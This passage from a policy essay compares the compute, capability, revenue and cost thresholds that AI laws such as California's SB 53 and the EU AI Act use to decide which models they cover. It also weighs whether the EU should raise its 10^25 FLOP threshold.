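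A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information when it releases the model. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law requires planning for catastrophic risks but makes no presumption about whether a particular model poses them.

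New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits check a company's practices, and neither law presumes that any particular model is dangerous.

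None of the five rules contains a rebuttable presumption like the European one. In the American rules, the threshold defines who is covered, and a developer above it gains nothing by showing that its model is weak. This would be harsh if the duties were heavy, but publishing a safety framework costs a company much less than testing a model thoroughly. Developers therefore have less need of a way to contest coverage under the two laws closest to California's original disclosure-based approach.

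### What each kind of threshold gets right and wrong

A fixed compute threshold is easy to apply before training, and the result doesn't depend on what other companies do. Its main fault is that it covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper, including many that are far behind the most advanced ones.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exclude most of these models. But Kumar and Manning expect 81 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, about as many as the 77 they expect above 10^25 at the end of 2026, so the change would only postpone the problem by two years. More models that are efficient enough to rival the leaders could also fall below the higher threshold.

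A relative threshold does not need to be raised repeatedly. It could cover the ten to twenty most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues recommend, or every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The number of models covered then stays roughly constant, so the regulator can plan its staffing more easily. But a developer's duties depend on what its rivals train. Under the one-tenth rule, if the largest run so far used 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^26. If another company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and an unchanged model trained with 3 × 10^26 is no longer covered. Kumar and Manning describe a version that would fix the reference model for three months at a time, so developers would at least know the threshold when they start training. The regulator would still need to know how much compute the largest run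 used, and most leading developers keep that figure secret for their models.

Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from how it compares with the leading models. The same question applies to the Act's moving definition of high-impact capabilities.

A capability threshold covers models according to what they can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent checks on AI companies, defines frontier models and systems as those whose performance is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". This would include the best open-weight models, which Raschka put about three months behind, however little compute their developers used. But a capability threshold has the weaknesses of the tests it relies on, and it comes too late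 to require precautions during training. For an open-weight model, even a test shortly after release is too late, because nobody can recall the copies.

Thresholds based on a company's revenue or spending reflect the idea that safety depends as much on the organisation as on the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from the interaction of an AI company's systems, hardware and governance, and that a model can cause harm even if it never becomes part of a product. The Hugging Face breach supports their argument, since one of the OpenAI models involved had not been released. A rule that applies to the company can require it to control such models, whereas the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release.

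Revenue is also easy to verify from accounts, but it doesn't show what a company is building. A revenue threshold of $500 million alone would cover a supermarket chain that trained a small language model to answer customers' questions, but miss a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell yet. Research spending would be a better measure for the laboratory, though companies have some freedom to decide what counts as research.

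SB 1047 applied a cost threshold to each individual model. By the training cost estimates given earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $70 million to $160 million in 2024 and costs about $30 million to $80 million now. Many runs just above 10^26 FLOP would therefore cost too little to fall under the bill today. As computing gets cheaper, the amount of compute needed to reach a cost threshold rises automatically, but such a threshold can also exempt developers that find a cheaper way to reach the same capability.

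Most laws combine several conditions. Requiring all of them, as California does for its heavier duties, narrows the group covered and spares small companies, while requiring any one of them widens the group and helps to catch models that a single measure would miss.

### Three models under each rule

Three example models, the first two invented, show how the thresholds differ. The first is a leading model in 2026, trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the largest run so far, by a company with $20 billion in revenue. The second is an open-weight model three months behind the first, trained with only 6 × 10^24 FLOP by a company with $100 million in revenue. DeepSeek's R1 came close to this second example in early 2025. The third is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and released in 2024.

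| Threshold | Leading model | Cheap open-weight model | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Missed | Not covered |
| A tenth of the largest run | Covered | Missed | Not covered |
| The 20 largest runs | Covered | Missed | Not covered |
| Capability within a year of the best | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Developer's revenue above $500 million | Covered | Missed | Covered |
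| 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Covered | Missed | Not covered |
| 10^25 FLOP or capability within a year of the best | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Every rule covers the leading model, but only the rules that include a capability criterion cover the low-compute model, which is a reason to prefer them. Adjusting a compute threshold would not help much, because a line below 6 × 10^24 FLOP would also cover many weak models.

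It is less clear whether a rule should cover the Llama model. Anyone can still download it, but testing it again would probably reveal little, and Meta cannot monitor or retrieve copies that have been downloaded.

The last rule in the table is close to what Article 51 already provides, because a model can enter the upper tier through its compute or its capabilities. If the Commission exempted models like Llama 3.1 405B and promptly designated models like the cheap one, the Act would treat all three sensibly. But both steps require staff to examine individual models, which the compute threshold does not.

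### Whether Europe should move its threshold

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which changes technical parts of a law without a new legislative procedure, though the Parliament and the Council have at least three months to object. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators under the same provision, so it could introduce a capability measure this way.

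Pressure to use this power began before enforcement did. In July 2025, experts who had helped draft the risk-related parts of the code of practice called for a higher compute threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Campos reports that chairs of the drafting groups publicly suggested 10^26 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted an increase, to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, supported a revision along with a rebuttal mechanism, presumably one clearer than the procedure in Article 52.

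The Commission planned to brief the member states that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note from early 2026 then listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. This is awkward because the Commission would need better criteria to find efficient models below a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 experts and governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, and no amendment under Article 51(3) appears to have followed by early December.

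The strongest argument for raising the threshold comes from the Act itself. It defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, and a presumption that covers dozens of weaker models no longer singles out the most advanced ones. Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate of training compute for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and only two of these, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at that level would exclude the other 23, including Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4 and both of Mistral's models, and few people would now call any of them state of the art.

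The best argument for keeping the 10^25 FLOP threshold rests on the same efficiency gains that make it look outdated. A model trained with that much compute today is usually more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023. If lawmakers were right to worry about GPT-4, regulators should keep scrutinising the growing number of models above the threshold, because more companies can now build models that are at least as worrying. But this argument treats the threshold as a fixed level of danger, which neither the definition of high-impact capabilities nor Article 51(3) does. It would support a separate rule for abilities that remain dangerous after they are no longer new.

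A stable threshold also has practical advantages. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, and a developer that hired a safety team for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have wasted some of the money it spent if the threshold rose to 10^26 halfway through. Frequent changes also give companies and governments repeated chances to lobby for a threshold just above their own models. France, for example, might gain from a higher threshold because the French company Mistral trained Mistral Large 2 with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, although this doesn't weaken the technical case for raising it.

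A timetable would avoid most of these problems, because they come from unexpected changes. Erben and colleagues propose regular review periods with advice from expert groups, and SB 53 requires a Californian agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. The Commission could announce each new threshold a year in advance and apply it only to training runs that start afterwards. The threshold would still change, but developers would always know which one applied to the model they were planning.

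If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP that matched the leaders would still belong in the upper tier, but the Commission would have to find it instead of waiting for a notification. Until the AI Office can routinely test models below the threshold, the increase would spare it a known excess of paperwork on weak models but cause it to miss an unknown number of strong ones.
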